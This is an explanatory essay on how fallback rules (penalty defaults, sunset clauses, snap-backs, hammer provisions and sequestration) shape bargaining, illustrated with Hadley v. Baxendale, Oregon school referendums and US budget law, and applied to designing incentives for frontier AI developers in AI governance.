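# Default rules, sunset clauses and snap-backs in AI governance

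## How a fallback rule changes a bargain

Laws and contracts often state what happens if nobody acts or nobody agrees. A statute may expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, a suspended tariff may return if a trading partner breaks a promise, and a strict rule may take effect if a regulator misses a deadline. These provisions affect negotiations long before they take effect, because negotiators compare every offer with what they will get if the talks fail. When a legislature changes that fallback, it also changes which agreements they will accept.

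The same devices now appear in AI governance. The European Union's AI Act contains rules that apply if expected codes and standards do not arrive. In the United States, legislators are fighting over pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. If Congress enacts nothing, state AI laws stay in force. Other proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The practical question is which defaults would give those companies a reason to cooperate on safety by disclosing information, testing models, reporting incidents, giving outside evaluators access, and delaying a risky training run or release. Most of the relevant theory is older than the AI debate and comes from contract law, game theory and the study of school budgets.

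### The main devices

A default rule applies unless the parties, or the legislature, arrange something else. If two American companies agree on a sale but leave out the price, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial statute that US states have adopted, supplies a reasonable one, as Ben-Shahar (2009) notes in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*. A fallback provision is a clause stating what happens if an expected agreement, standard or decision does not arrive. The reversion point is the outcome if voters or legislators reject a proposal, or if talks fail. For a school district that must win a referendum on its budget, the reversion point might be last year's budget, or no money at all.

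Lawmakers can choose a default rule with different aims. A majoritarian default copies what most parties would have chosen, so they can leave it in place and save the cost of drafting. The ordinary rule that a seller who breaks a contract compensates the buyer is a plausible example, since most buyers and sellers would write something like it themselves. A penalty default gives at least one party a rule it dislikes, so that party has a reason to disclose information or agree to a different term. A rule that denies compensation for unusual losses unless the customer mentioned them beforehand can work this way.

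A sunset clause ends a law or programme on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US "Vietnam tax surcharge" of 1968 had a two-year sunset clause, according to *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011). A snap-back restores a suspended tariff, sanction or duty when somebody breaches a condition, without a new decision to impose it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for United Nations sanctions to return in a similar way.

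A hammer provision is a statutory rule that takes effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) describes a well-known one in US hazardous-waste law, under which severe restrictions on landfills would apply unless the Environmental Protection Agency wrote its own regulations by a certain date. Sequestration, the automatic cancellation of US federal spending when Congress misses a budget target, is similar. A safe harbour protects a firm from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions. Under California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure on toxic chemicals, a business does not have to warn the public if it keeps exposures below a figure that a state agency has published.

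### How a disliked rule can force disclosure

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). The usual view was that a good default rule copies what the parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner observed that some rules of contract law seem harsher than that, and argued that the harshness is useful when one side would rather withhold information that the other needs.

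Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. The shaft in Hadley's mill broke, and he hired Baxendale to carry it to a manufacturer, who needed it as a model for the replacement. Baxendale was late, and the mill shut down for five days. The court refused to award Hadley the lost profits because they were unforeseeable, as Geis (2005) recounts in *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*.

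This refusal can be efficient. Suppose that nine customers in ten lose £10 if a delivery is late, and the tenth loses £500. If the carrier must compensate every loss in full, the tenth customer does best to say nothing and get £500 of cover at the ordinary price. The carrier cannot tell which parcel is urgent, so it takes no special care of it. Under the *Hadley* rule, a silent customer recovers only the £10 that anybody could have foreseen. The tenth customer now has a reason to tell the carrier about the larger loss, and the carrier can then charge more and take more care. The other nine don't need to say anything, because the default already covers their loss.

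The argument depends on what share of customers have a lot at stake. If nine in ten stood to lose £500, nearly everybody would have to negotiate around the rule, and full compensation might be the cheaper default. To find out which case holds in some real markets, Geis used marketing data on what people would pay for a pen, a slice of cake and a can of Coca-Cola to simulate each rule's effect on overall welfare. The *Hadley* rule did better in all three markets. The result could reverse if the customers with most at stake were also much more likely to suffer such losses, or if they faced much higher costs in negotiating a different term. Geis also assumed perfect competition among sellers, which is very different from a negotiation between a government and a handful of very large firms.

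A penalty default can also fail to make people disclose what they know. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, objected that the theory treats the loss from a broken contract as certain, when it is a matter of chance. Once losses are only probable, customers with quite different risks may all prefer to stay silent, and the carrier learns nothing. Adler later agreed with the theory's defenders, in *Hadley reprise*, that a penalty default may still separate the customers efficiently in some circumstances, perhaps a broad range of them. Whether people disclose therefore depends on how much disclosure would hurt them. A company that expects tighter regulation if it admits a danger has a reason to stay silent, and the default must be unwelcome enough to outweigh that reason.

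Eric Posner raised a more basic objection in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006). *Hadley* itself shows how he could be right. If most customers suffer only ordinary losses, most customers and carriers would choose a rule that compensates only those losses. The rule is then a majoritarian default that happens to prompt a minority of customers to disclose information. In the same symposium, the economist Maskin asked in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules* whether penalty defaults have any theoretical rationale. Ayres (2006) replied to both in *Ya-Huh* that penalty defaults exist in contract law and should exist. In an earlier dispute with Posner, Ayres had also called it a "straw man" to suppose that modern scholars use economics to predict current legal rules.

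Posner's point about contract doctrine matters much less for legislation, because a legislature can write a penalty default on purpose, whether or not judges ever did. Geis reports another of Posner's criticisms that applies rather well to legislation. Posner doubted that lawmakers could ever gather enough data, or add up enough competing effects, to know which default is best. A legislature deciding how harsh to make a default for AI developers has the same problem and even less data to work with.

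Karkkainen extends the idea from contracts to regulation and treats Proposition 65 as the model case. The measure requires businesses to give a "clear and reasonable warning" to anyone they expose to listed carcinogens and reproductive toxins. It does not define that phrase, so a factory that publishes a warning in the newspaper may still lose a lawsuit over whether enough of the right people saw it. Penalties run up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue. A business can defend itself by showing that the exposure poses no significant risk, but it bears the burden of proof, and the science is often uncertain.

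A state agency can end the uncertainty by publishing a numerical exposure standard for a chemical, and a business that meets the standard is legally safe. Polluters therefore gain from having standards set quickly, whereas they usually gain from delay. Karkkainen argues that this gives them an unusual incentive to hand over toxicity data and help defend the numbers. California had set nearly three hundred such standards by the time Karkkainen wrote. David Roe, who helped to write the measure, credits it with an 85 per cent fall in the state's air emissions of carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, against a 50 per cent fall nationally. But Roe is not a neutral judge, and other rules were also pushing emissions down in those years, including a federal requirement to publish toxic releases. The number of standards is better evidence for the mechanism than the fall in emissions, because the default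 was supposed to produce standards.

### Who gains when failure gets worse

A default also shifts the terms of an agreement between people who hide nothing from each other. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) is the classic account. It models a local budget vote in which only one official, the "agenda setter", can make a proposal. Voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, spending goes to a level already fixed by law, called the reversion point. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind a school superintendent who wants as large a budget as possible. Voters would like a more moderate budget, but they can't choose one, so each of them considers only whether the superintendent's figure is better than the reversion point.

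The same reasoning applies to a safety law whose strictness is measured from 0 to 100. The pivotal legislator, whose vote decides whether a bill passes, wants 40 and dislikes departures in either direction equally. The legislator who controls the proposal wants 80. If the bill's failure would leave strictness at 30, the pivotal legislator will accept anything within 10 points of 40, so the proposer can get at most 50. If failure would leave strictness at 0, the pivotal legislator will accept anything within 40 points, so this worse fallback lets the proposer get the full 80.

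Nothing in the model requires the proposer to favour strict rules. The table adds a proposer who wants almost no regulation, at 10.

| Strictness if the bill fails | What the pivotal legislator accepts | Result if the proposer wants 80 | Result if the proposer wants 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 80 | 80 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 only | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 20 to 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 to 100 | 80 | 10 |

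A reversion point far from what the pivotal legislator wants, in either direction, gives power to whoever writes the bill. A drastic default therefore does not necessarily favour advocates of strict AI rules, though they sometimes assume it must. In the bottom row, the default is as drastic as it can be, and a proposer close to the industry still gets 10.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a large majority of voters may be better off if the budget setter can impose some tax without asking them. If voters must approve every dollar, a "no" vote leaves them with no service, and the setter can exploit that. The model assumes one vote, full turnout and no uncertainty about what voters want, and it leaves out coalition-building and vote trading. Drafters have much less power in a legislature where members can amend a bill than they do in a referendum.

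Oregon's school spending law offered a real test. It let each district spend up to a set amount without a vote and required voters' approval for anything more. The amount depended on a figure that was tied to the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year. It therefore varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with their schools' current needs, and no superintendent could change it.

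Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied these referendums in *If at First You Don't Succeed*. In many districts the reversion was too low to run the schools, and in some a failed vote had closed them for several months. Such closures were rare, partly because districts could hold another vote. Of the 111 districts in the sample that held budget elections in 1971, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. The statistical results supported the theory of agenda control, though both sides made mistakes that the simple model rules out. Voters underestimated how much aid their district received from the state, which made a failed vote look worse than it was and helped the superintendent.

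That study also suggests a limit to how harsh a default needs to be. Its model treats every fallback budget too low to keep schools open as an equally strong threat, so cutting the budget further gives the superintendent nothing more to bargain with.

In 1987 Oregon changed the reversion, which had often been zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990 a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending, in cash terms, if its voters rejected the proposed budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used the change to test the theory again in *The twilight of the setter?* If superintendents had been winning larger budgets because voters feared the reversion, their advantage should have shrunk once the reversion became less severe. Corcoran and colleagues found that it did shrink, and that the safety net "sharply limited" the setter's ability to use the reversion as a threat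 to win approval for relatively large budgets. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of rich and poor districts, because the state altered the fallback while the basic method of deciding budgets by referendum stayed in place. However, it covers only one state over four years, and voters who faced a single kind of public service.

### Equal pain and unequal pain

The Oregon superintendent made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Talks between a government and an industry usually go back and forth, and for bargaining of that kind economists often use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each party has a fallback payoff, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallback payoffs. When the parties are dividing a fixed sum, and value each unit of it equally, this comes to a simple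 rule: each party takes its fallback payoff, and the two split the remainder equally. If the sum is 100 and the fallback payoffs are *a* and *b*, the first party receives

*a* + (100 − *a* − *b*) / 2

and the second party receives the rest.

With fallback payoffs of (0, 0), each party gets 50. Now suppose that a law lowers the fallback payoffs to (−50, −50). Agreement then produces a joint gain of 200, and each party receives −50 + 200/2, which is again 50. Each now gains 100 by agreeing instead of 50, so the equal penalty gives both more reason to agree without changing the split.

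If the fallback payoffs are (0, 40) instead, the second party first gets its 40 and the two split the remaining 60 equally, so the first party ends with 30 and the second with 70. A frontier developer that can go on training and selling models if talks over a safety law collapse is roughly in the second party's position. Threatening each side with a further loss of 50 would not help the government, because the fallback payoffs would become (−50, −10) and the division would still be 30 to 70. A default that lowered only the developer's payoff by 40 would bring the fallback payoffs back to (0, 0) and the division to 50 each.

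Fallback payoffs are only one source of bargaining power. Ben-Shahar distinguishes between creating the "pie" and dividing it, and points out that the division also depends on the bargaining procedure, each party's patience and how much delay hurts it. A company with a product to launch next month may concede sooner than its fallback payoff alone would suggest. Nash also assumes that the parties will reach an agreement whenever one would benefit them both. Real parties sometimes misjudge each other or cannot make their own members accept a deal. For example, Congress devised across-the-board cuts in 2011 to pressure itself into a budget agreement, but the cuts took effect in 2013.

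### When today's compromise becomes tomorrow's default

So far the reversion point has been fixed by law from outside the bargain. In most legislatures, though, it is the last law passed, which stays in force until there are enough votes to change it. Dziuda and Loeper showed that this can make people refuse compromises they would otherwise welcome.

Their leading example is public spending. In a recession, conservative and liberal legislators may both want the government to spend more, but in normal times they disagree. If the extra spending continues until both sides agree to end it, conservatives may oppose it even while they think it is needed, because they can foresee that liberals will block its removal once the recession is over. Liberals likewise have reason to refuse cuts during a boom, because conservatives could later block their reversal.

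Suppose that extra spending benefits the conservatives by 2 this year, during the recession, and harms them by 5 next year, when the economy has recovered. The liberals gain from it in both years. If the spending continues by default, a "yes" vote leaves the conservatives worse off by 3 over the two years, so they vote "no", and both sides lose the benefit during the recession. If the spending expires after one year, the conservatives gain 2 from a "yes" vote, so they vote for it. The liberals would prefer two years of spending, but they still prefer one year to none.

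In the formal model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies as circumstances change. A new policy needs the consent of both, and whatever they adopt becomes the default for the next round. Each player therefore votes for the policy he or she wants as the default, unless the other policy's immediate advantage is large enough. This bias reinforces itself because it makes disagreement more frequent, disagreement makes the existing default last longer, and players have more reason to defend a default that lasts longer. If the players care enough about the future, the process can end in complete gridlock, with a policy that no longer responds to events. In an earlier version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2010) found that even players with very similar preferences can behave like opponents.

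Requiring more votes to change a policy makes the bias worse, because more people have to agree and each of them has more reason to guard a favourable default. The bias disappears when a single pivotal voter can change the policy at will, because that voter can always undo today's choice tomorrow. Most democracies are far from that condition, since second chambers, vetoes and courts mean that changing the law usually requires the consent of several people who want different things.

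A sunset clause helps by separating the two decisions. If the law returns to a fixed default on a known date, voting for a measure today does not change the starting point for later negotiations, so legislators can judge the measure on present circumstances. Dziuda and Loeper (2010) found that a fixed default of this kind raises overall welfare under fairly mild conditions. They qualified this in their 2011 version, where the gain is clear when the shocks that affect everybody are temporary and do not recur. If the shocks do recur, as recessions do, the default may need to vary with conditions, much as many countries index pensions to inflation.

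AI legislation fits this account quite well, since nobody who votes for a rule this year knows what models will be able to do when it next comes up for amendment. A legislator who thinks a strict rule is right for now may still fear being stuck with it, and one who would accept a light rule for now may have the same fear. But the effect of a sunset clause also depends on what applies after the law expires. If a safety law of strictness 50 lapses to 0, opponents of regulation can end it by preventing a vote on renewal, even if they lack the votes to repeal it. Dziuda and Loeper's case for sunsets is theoretical, so judging how much this problem weakens it requires looking at the record of actual expiring statutes.

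### Five tests for a default

The theory suggests five questions to ask of any particular default rule, in AI law or elsewhere.

1. *Does the default hurt the party whose cooperation lawmakers want?* In the Nash example, equal pain left the division where it was, and only a loss that fell on the developer improved the government's share. The *Hadley* rule likewise puts the cost of silence on the person who has the information. A default that mainly burdens the public, or the regulator, gives a developer little reason to disclose anything.

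2. *Does it take effect without a new decision?* If a minister, an agency or a majority must first vote to apply the penalty, the parties will bargain over that vote as well. The true reversion point is then whatever they expect the vote to produce, which may be nothing.

3. *Is it hard to cancel?* A legislature can usually repeal its own threat, and everybody at the table knows it. Go back to the pivotal legislator who wants strictness of 40 and accepts 80 when failure means 0. Suppose there is an even chance that colleagues would step in after a failure and restore the old level of 30. If the legislator's dislike grows in proportion to distance, the expected distance falls from 40 points to 25, and the most he or she will accept falls from 80 to 65.

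4. *Can the party escape it by conduct that others can verify?* A polluter in California can meet a published number, and a customer can tell the carrier what a late delivery would cost. A duty to "take safety seriously" offers no such exit, because a careless firm can claim to have done it as easily as a careful one. The terms of the exit need as much attention as the default, and *Regulating Opt-Out*, a later article by Ayres, turns to exactly that question: how the law should regulate the means by which parties contract around a default. For an AI developer the conduct might be a completed outside test, an incident report filed on time, or access that evaluators confirm they received.

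5. *Is it tolerable if it does take effect?* Oregon's schools really did close. Lawmakers who choose a default in the belief that nobody would ever let it happen should expect it to happen some of the time. This pulls against the first test, since a default that everybody can live with threatens nobody. The way to satisfy both is to find a default that is costly for the developer and bearable for everyone else, such as a delayed release in place of a ban on services that hospitals already use.

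## Automatic budget cuts that were meant never to happen

In 2011 Congress devised a new version of sequestration, the across-the-board budget cuts it had first tried in 1985. The idea is that members will meet a budget target to avoid cuts that most of them would hate. In practice they have usually moved the target or cancelled the cuts, but in 2013 they let the cuts happen.

### How a sequester works

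Congress votes every year on discretionary spending, which pays for the armed forces and most government departments. Mandatory spending continues under standing laws without an annual vote, and includes Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. A sequester can cut both kinds.

Congress sets a target, which may be a maximum deficit, a cap on discretionary spending, or a requirement that new laws add nothing to the deficit. The Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president, then adds up what Congress has enacted. If the total misses the target, the president must order cuts, and the office takes the same percentage from every account that the law does not exempt or protect.

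The Senate Budget Committee's bulletin *Informed Budgeteer* (2011) gives an example based on the 2012 cap on security spending, which was $684 billion. If Congress had appropriated $691 billion, the office would have cut each account by 1.01 per cent to remove the extra $7 billion. Exemptions make the cut deeper for the remaining accounts. If $191 billion had been exempt, the office would have had to cut the other $500 billion by 1.4 per cent.

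The method is deliberately crude. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst writing for the think tank CSIS (2016), compares it to making a household cut its rent and insurance by the same percentage as its restaurant meals.

### The deficit targets of 1985

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a maximum deficit for each year and required automatic cuts to both defence and domestic programmes if the deficit exceeded it. Social Security, the public pension system, was exempt. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) recounts how lawmakers got around the Act by using accounting gimmicks and shifting the targets. A recession began in the summer of 1990. Tax revenue falls in a recession, so keeping to the schedule would have required very large cuts when the economy was already weak, and Congress replaced the targets that year.

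The 1985 Act penalised Congress for an outcome it only partly controlled. The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 applied to Congress's own decisions. It capped annual appropriations and introduced a "pay-as-you-go" rule, under which Congress had to offset any tax cut or new mandatory spending. Kysar writes that these rules never triggered a sequester before they expired in 2002. Harrison says the government used sequestration several times in the 1980s and 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with Kysar's account unless those cases fell mostly under the older Act.

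Either way, Congress also found ways around the new rules. It once paid for some temporary tax breaks by repealing another provision that reduced revenue, then soon reinstated that provision without paying for it.

### The committee and the fallback of 2011

In the summer of 2011 the federal government had nearly reached its legal borrowing limit. House Republicans refused to raise the limit unless Democrats agreed to spending cuts of the same size. The standoff ended on 2 August, when President Obama signed the Budget Control Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011*, the Act allowed at least $2.1 trillion of new borrowing and capped discretionary spending for ten years, and the Congressional Budget Office expected the caps to save $917 billion.

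Congress left the harder questions, about taxes and large benefit programmes, to a new joint committee of six Democrats and six Republicans, soon known as the Supercommittee. Its goal was another $1.5 trillion of deficit reduction over ten years, although $1.2 trillion would be enough to avoid the automatic cuts. Seven of the twelve members had to approve a plan by 23 November. Both chambers would vote on it by 23 December, with no amendments or Senate filibuster allowed, and the plan had to become law by 15 January 2012.

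If that failed, the fallback provision would make up any shortfall from the $1.2 trillion. The Senate Budget Committee calculated the effect if Congress enacted none of that amount and if it enacted $720 billion of it.

| Billions of dollars | Nothing enacted | $720 billion enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from $1.2 trillion | 1,200 | 480 |
| Assumed saving on interest (18 per cent) | 216 | 86 |
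| Cuts needed, 2013 to 2021 | 984 | 394 |
| Cuts needed each year | 109 | 44 |
| Defence share of each year's cuts | 55 | 22 |
| Share for all other spending | 55 | 22 |

Defence made up about a sixth of federal spending apart from interest, but it had to bear half the cuts. On the committee's illustrative figures, it would lose about 10 per cent in 2013. The other half would have come to 5 per cent of non-defence spending, but the Act limited the cut in Medicare to 2 per cent. Other programmes had to make up the difference, which raised their cut to 7.8 per cent. Social Security, Medicaid (health care for people on low incomes), food stamps, unemployment benefits and veterans' pensions were exempt.

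The equal split threatened spending that each party cared about, since Republicans generally wanted to protect the defence budget and Democrats the domestic one. Like the equal penalty in the Nash example, it gave both more reason to agree without giving either an advantage.

The Supercommittee announced on 21 November 2011 that it could not agree. Thurber (2012), in *Agony, Angst, and the Failure of the Supercommittee*, describes the last offers. Democrats proposed between $2 trillion and $3 trillion of deficit reduction through spending cuts and higher taxes. Republicans proposed more than $2 trillion, nearly all from spending cuts. Each side made a small concession, but not enough to satisfy the other. Republicans offered $300 billion in new revenue, which was too much for colleagues who had pledged never to raise taxes, and Democrats offered hundreds of billions in health savings, which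 angered their own supporters.

The first cuts were due on 2 January 2013, but Congress postponed them at the last minute and they began in March. That year they were made by sequester, which cut spending by a uniform percentage within each group of accounts. From 2014 the Act instead lowered the caps on discretionary spending and let Congress choose what to cut to stay within them, while an annual sequester of mandatory programmes continued.

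Congress then began to loosen the caps. The law that postponed the cuts had already raised the 2013 caps slightly, partly by lowering those for 2014. A deal in December 2013 raised the caps for 2014 and 2015, and another in November 2015 raised them for 2016 and 2017. Defence and non-defence spending got equal increases each time. The fallback had also treated the two equally, and that equal split seems to have carried over into the later deals.

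### Why the threat did not produce a deal

A single defector from either party could have given the Supercommittee its seventh vote, but there was none. Thurber thought the gap between the parties was almost certainly the largest reason for the failure. The fallback contained no tax increase, so it was better for many Republicans than anything Democrats would sign. It spared Medicaid and Social Security and barely touched Medicare, so it was better for many Democrats than what Republicans wanted. Suppose the automatic cuts rate 10 for each party on a scale of political pain, and accepting the other party's terms rates 15. Both parties then choose the cuts, even though both dislike them.

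Thurber also argues that Congress would not have delayed the cuts for more than a year if it had really wanted to force a decision. The delay put the cuts after the November 2012 election, which each party could hope to win. The cuts also looked easy to cancel. A week before the deadline, the Senate Budget Committee's bulletin noted that Congress and the president would have "a whole year" to change the law. Within a month of starting work, members of the Supercommittee were discussing how to undo the defence cuts, which were half of the penalty. *When the Supercommittee Fails* (Buchanan, 2011) reported that some Republicans had already proposed dropping that half.

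The delay seems to have mattered less than the disagreement between the parties. By the end of 2012, the election was over and the cuts were days away. If the delay had been the main obstacle, Congress should have reached the large bargain then. Instead, it postponed the cuts by two months and then let them begin. The members who had expected the cuts to be cancelled were mostly wrong, at least in 2013.

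Another explanation is that the cuts did not fall on the negotiators themselves. They fell on agencies, their staff, contractors and the people who used their services. Voters might have punished the negotiators, but they divided the blame. In a Gallup poll taken on the day the Supercommittee gave up, 55 per cent blamed both parties' members equally, 24 per cent mainly blamed the Republicans and 15 per cent the Democrats. Even the damage to agencies was slow to appear because, as Harrison explains, the caps limit the authority to spend, which can take several years to turn into payments. Before the cuts, the deputy defence secretary had told Congress that "the wolf's at the door", and an industry association had predicted the loss of more than a million jobs.

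This last explanation is plausible but hard to separate from the others, because members of Congress do care about military bases and employers in their districts. It may explain why the threat was mild, but the distance between the parties better explains why a mild threat was not enough.

### Did the law restrain spending anyway?

The Act can look more successful if its purpose was to cut spending, with or without a grand bargain. Harrison points out that in 2014, 2015 and 2016 Congress appropriated money at the revised caps, so annual budgets needed no further sequester. Under the original caps, defence would have received roughly $1 trillion less over ten years than Obama had proposed earlier in 2011. When Congress raised the caps, it did so through explicit deals that started from the lower figure. A reversion point works the same way in Romer and Rosenthal's model, shaping the agreement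 even when nobody wants the reversion itself.

However, the caps rose automatically to cover any money that Congress and the president labelled as war funding, and the Act did not define that label tightly. Harrison estimates that the Defense Department used it to add $25 billion to $30 billion a year to its ordinary budget. Congress also raised the caps themselves. The August 2011 caps, which applied before any fallback, allowed $1,236 billion of discretionary spending in 2021. Congress later raised the 2021 limits to $672 billion for defence and $627 billion for everything else, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act*. The new total of $1,299 billion was above the original cap, so by 2021 nothing remained of the extra cuts that the fallback had imposed on annual budgets.

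The sequester of mandatory programmes lasted much longer. Its original schedule ended in 2021, but the Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) mentions a separate order applying it to 2026. A penalty that Congress designed to be intolerable has become an ordinary source of savings. Kysar likewise concludes that the 2011 sequester became "the new status quo". The Act shows that a default can lower spending for several years without bringing about the agreement its drafters wanted.

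### A penalty that Congress always cancels

Congress revived the pay-as-you-go rule in the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010. The Office of Management and Budget keeps two running totals, called scorecards, of what new tax and mandatory spending laws add to the deficit. One averages the cost over five years and the other over ten. If Congress passes laws that cost $10 billion over five years and $40 billion over ten, the office enters $2 billion a year on the first scorecard and $4 billion a year on the second. If either scorecard shows a debit for the coming budget year when a congressional session ends, the president has 14 days to order cuts in mandatory programmes that will remove the larger debit.

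No president has issued such an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) describes how Congress avoided one. Between 2010 and 2025, Congress passed 82 measures whose costs or savings were kept off the scorecards, wholly or in part. Some were labeled as emergencies or fell under exceptions in the 2010 Act, and others contained a sentence exempting themselves. Five more laws erased existing balances. In total, Congress excluded or erased $17.07 trillion from the ten-year scorecard. The largest single exclusion, $3.9 trillion, was in the American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012, which also postponed the 2013 sequester. Both parties have used these methods, for tax cuts and for spending.

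The tax law of July 2025, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, tested the rule on a much larger scale. Republicans passed it through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes "extraneous" provisions. A clause exempting the law from pay-as-you-go might have counted as extraneous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation*. The cost therefore went on the scorecards, and Congress needed another law to remove it.

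The estimated cost of the tax law depended on what it was compared with. Lynch (2026), of the Congressional Research Service, reports two official estimates for 2025 to 2034, one showing that the law raised deficits by $3.4 trillion and the other that it reduced them by $366 billion. Much of the law extended tax cuts that were about to expire, and an extension appears to cost nothing if the analyst assumes the cuts would have continued anyway. The Office of Management and Budget objected to the method the 2010 Act required and said the law saved $1.4 trillion, but it followed the Act and recorded the cost. Together with the year's other laws, this produced debits of $529 billion a year on the five-year scorecard and $444 billion a year on the ten-year one.

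The debits never led to any cuts. In November 2025 Congress passed a funding bill to end a government shutdown, with a provision that set both scorecards to zero. There was nothing left to enforce when the Office of Management and Budget published its report in January 2026. A year earlier, Congress had also erased $2.4 trillion from the ten-year scorecard. Some of that came from laws passed in 2021 and 2022, whose penalties Congress had already postponed.

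The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* estimates that, without the waiver, the government would have had to cut up to $200 billion of mandatory spending. This is far less than the $529 billion debit, because many of the largest programmes are exempt and the cut in Medicare cannot exceed 4 per cent. The rule would have cut Medicare and other programmes but left the tax cuts in place, so legislators who had opposed the tax law had as much reason as anyone to support the waiver.

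Congress canceled the pay-as-you-go cuts every time but let the 2013 cuts happen, probably in part because some legislators preferred the 2013 cuts to the available alternatives, particularly Republicans who had demanded lower spending. Hardly anybody wanted the pay-as-you-go cuts, so Congress could easily add a waiver to any bill it had to pass. A very severe penalty can therefore be weaker than a moderate one. If legislators want a harsh default for AI developers to last, they need one that somebody with the power to block a repeal would rather keep. They would likely cancel a ban that would shut down services used by millions of voters, as Congress did with the pay-as-you-go cuts.

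### Laws that adjust themselves

Kysar thinks sequestration has deeper problems than poor calibration. A threat that is too mild fails to move anybody, and one that is too severe leads Congress to evade or repeal it. She considers Gramm-Rudman-Hollings and the 1990 rules too severe and the 2011 Act too mild, and says nobody can reliably tell in advance how severe a threat should be. Even a well-chosen threat only puts pressure on Congress to act. The same disagreements, crowded agenda and lobbyists may still be in the way at the deadline, and every extra vote is another chance to get round the rule.

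Her alternative is "dynamic legislation", a law that changes automatically in response to measured conditions, by a formula Congress approved beforehand. The simplest example is indexing income tax to inflation. Suppose people pay 10 per cent on their first $10,000 of income and 25 per cent on the rest. Someone who earns $20,000 then pays $3,500, or 17.5 per cent. If prices and wages both rise by a tenth, the same person earns $22,000 and pays $4,000, or 18.2 per cent, although the money buys no more than before. With indexing, the 10 per cent band grows to $11,000 and the tax stays at 17.5 per cent of income.

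Before Congress adopted indexing in 1981, it dealt with this creeping increase through occasional tax cuts, which also let members reward favoured groups. Indexing then kept the tax schedule in line with inflation without a vote. Unlike a sequester, which Congress must act to avoid even though almost nobody wants it, an indexed law keeps the original bargain in place unless the people who want to change it find the votes.

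A mild default can also take the place of a threat. Kysar describes a proposal by Louk and Gamage to continue last year's budget, adjusted for population and the economy, if a legislature fails to pass a new one. The proposal resembles the safety net that Oregon gave its school districts in 1987, and it would remove much of the advantage negotiators can gain by threatening a shutdown.

But Congress can still override or repeal a law that adjusts automatically. Medicare used to set doctors' fees by a formula designed to keep spending sustainable. As Kysar acknowledges in a footnote, Congress overrode the limits more often than not, and it repealed the formula in 2015. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Why Congress can't avoid Medicare cuts to docs* that Congress still regularly passes "doc fixes" to stop scheduled cuts. Few people lobby against inflation indexing because it protects taxpayers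 and pensioners, whereas the Medicare formula took money from an organised profession. Kysar's best examples may have lasted because their adjustments were popular, and a self-adjusting burden on a handful of wealthy AI companies would be closer to the Medicare case.

Kysar admits other limits. Congress has to work out beforehand which conditions matter and how the law should respond, which is much easier when one number captures the problem. Economists still argue about how to measure even inflation, which is simpler than most things a law might track. A badly chosen number can also do harm. In 2014 Oklahoma tied tax cuts to forecasts of revenue instead of revenue it had received. The forecasts triggered a tax cut while the state's deficit was growing rapidly, and the legislature had to repeal the trigger before a second cut took effect. The District of Columbia tied its tax cuts to actual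 revenue, and they went ahead in 2018 after revenue had risen.

Kysar also expects legislators who know little about the future, but want to keep control of policy, to use sunset clauses or threats, because a formula requires them to know more. Legislators writing AI law are mostly in that position. If a law automatically required stricter testing when a frontier developer reported more serious incidents, for example, the developer would have a reason to report fewer. Indexing works in large part because no taxpayer can change the inflation rate, and a formula for AI developers would need a measure that they can't change either.

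## Strict rules that apply if a regulator misses its deadline

A hammer provision brings in a strict rule if an agency misses its deadline. Congress uses it to threaten the agency and the firms that the agency regulates, which would have to go back to Congress to get the threat cancelled. With a sequester, Congress threatens itself and can cancel the threat whenever it likes.

### Why firms start to want a rule

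Suppose a factory owner sends waste to a landfill for $100 a tonne, and a regulator is drafting a rule that would require treatment first and raise the cost to $250. Each year of delay saves the owner $150 a tonne, which is a reason to dispute the science, hold back data and sue. Now suppose Congress bans landfilling that waste from a fixed date unless the regulator has issued a rule, and the next cheapest disposal method costs $900 a tonne. After that date, the owner pays $650 a tonne more without the rule than with it. The owner still wants a lenient rule, but now also wants the regulator to finish on time.

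The factory may hope that Congress will lift the ban and bring back the $100 price. On these figures, waiting makes sense only if the factory thinks the chance of that is above about 81 per cent. But a very harsh ban can make Congress more likely to step in, as happened with the pay-as-you-go cuts.

A hammer also changes what firms can gain by challenging a rule in court. Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, argues that an industry usually has nothing to lose by suing, because winning leaves it unregulated. If a strict statutory default would replace the rule, the industry must first consider whether it prefers the rule to the default.

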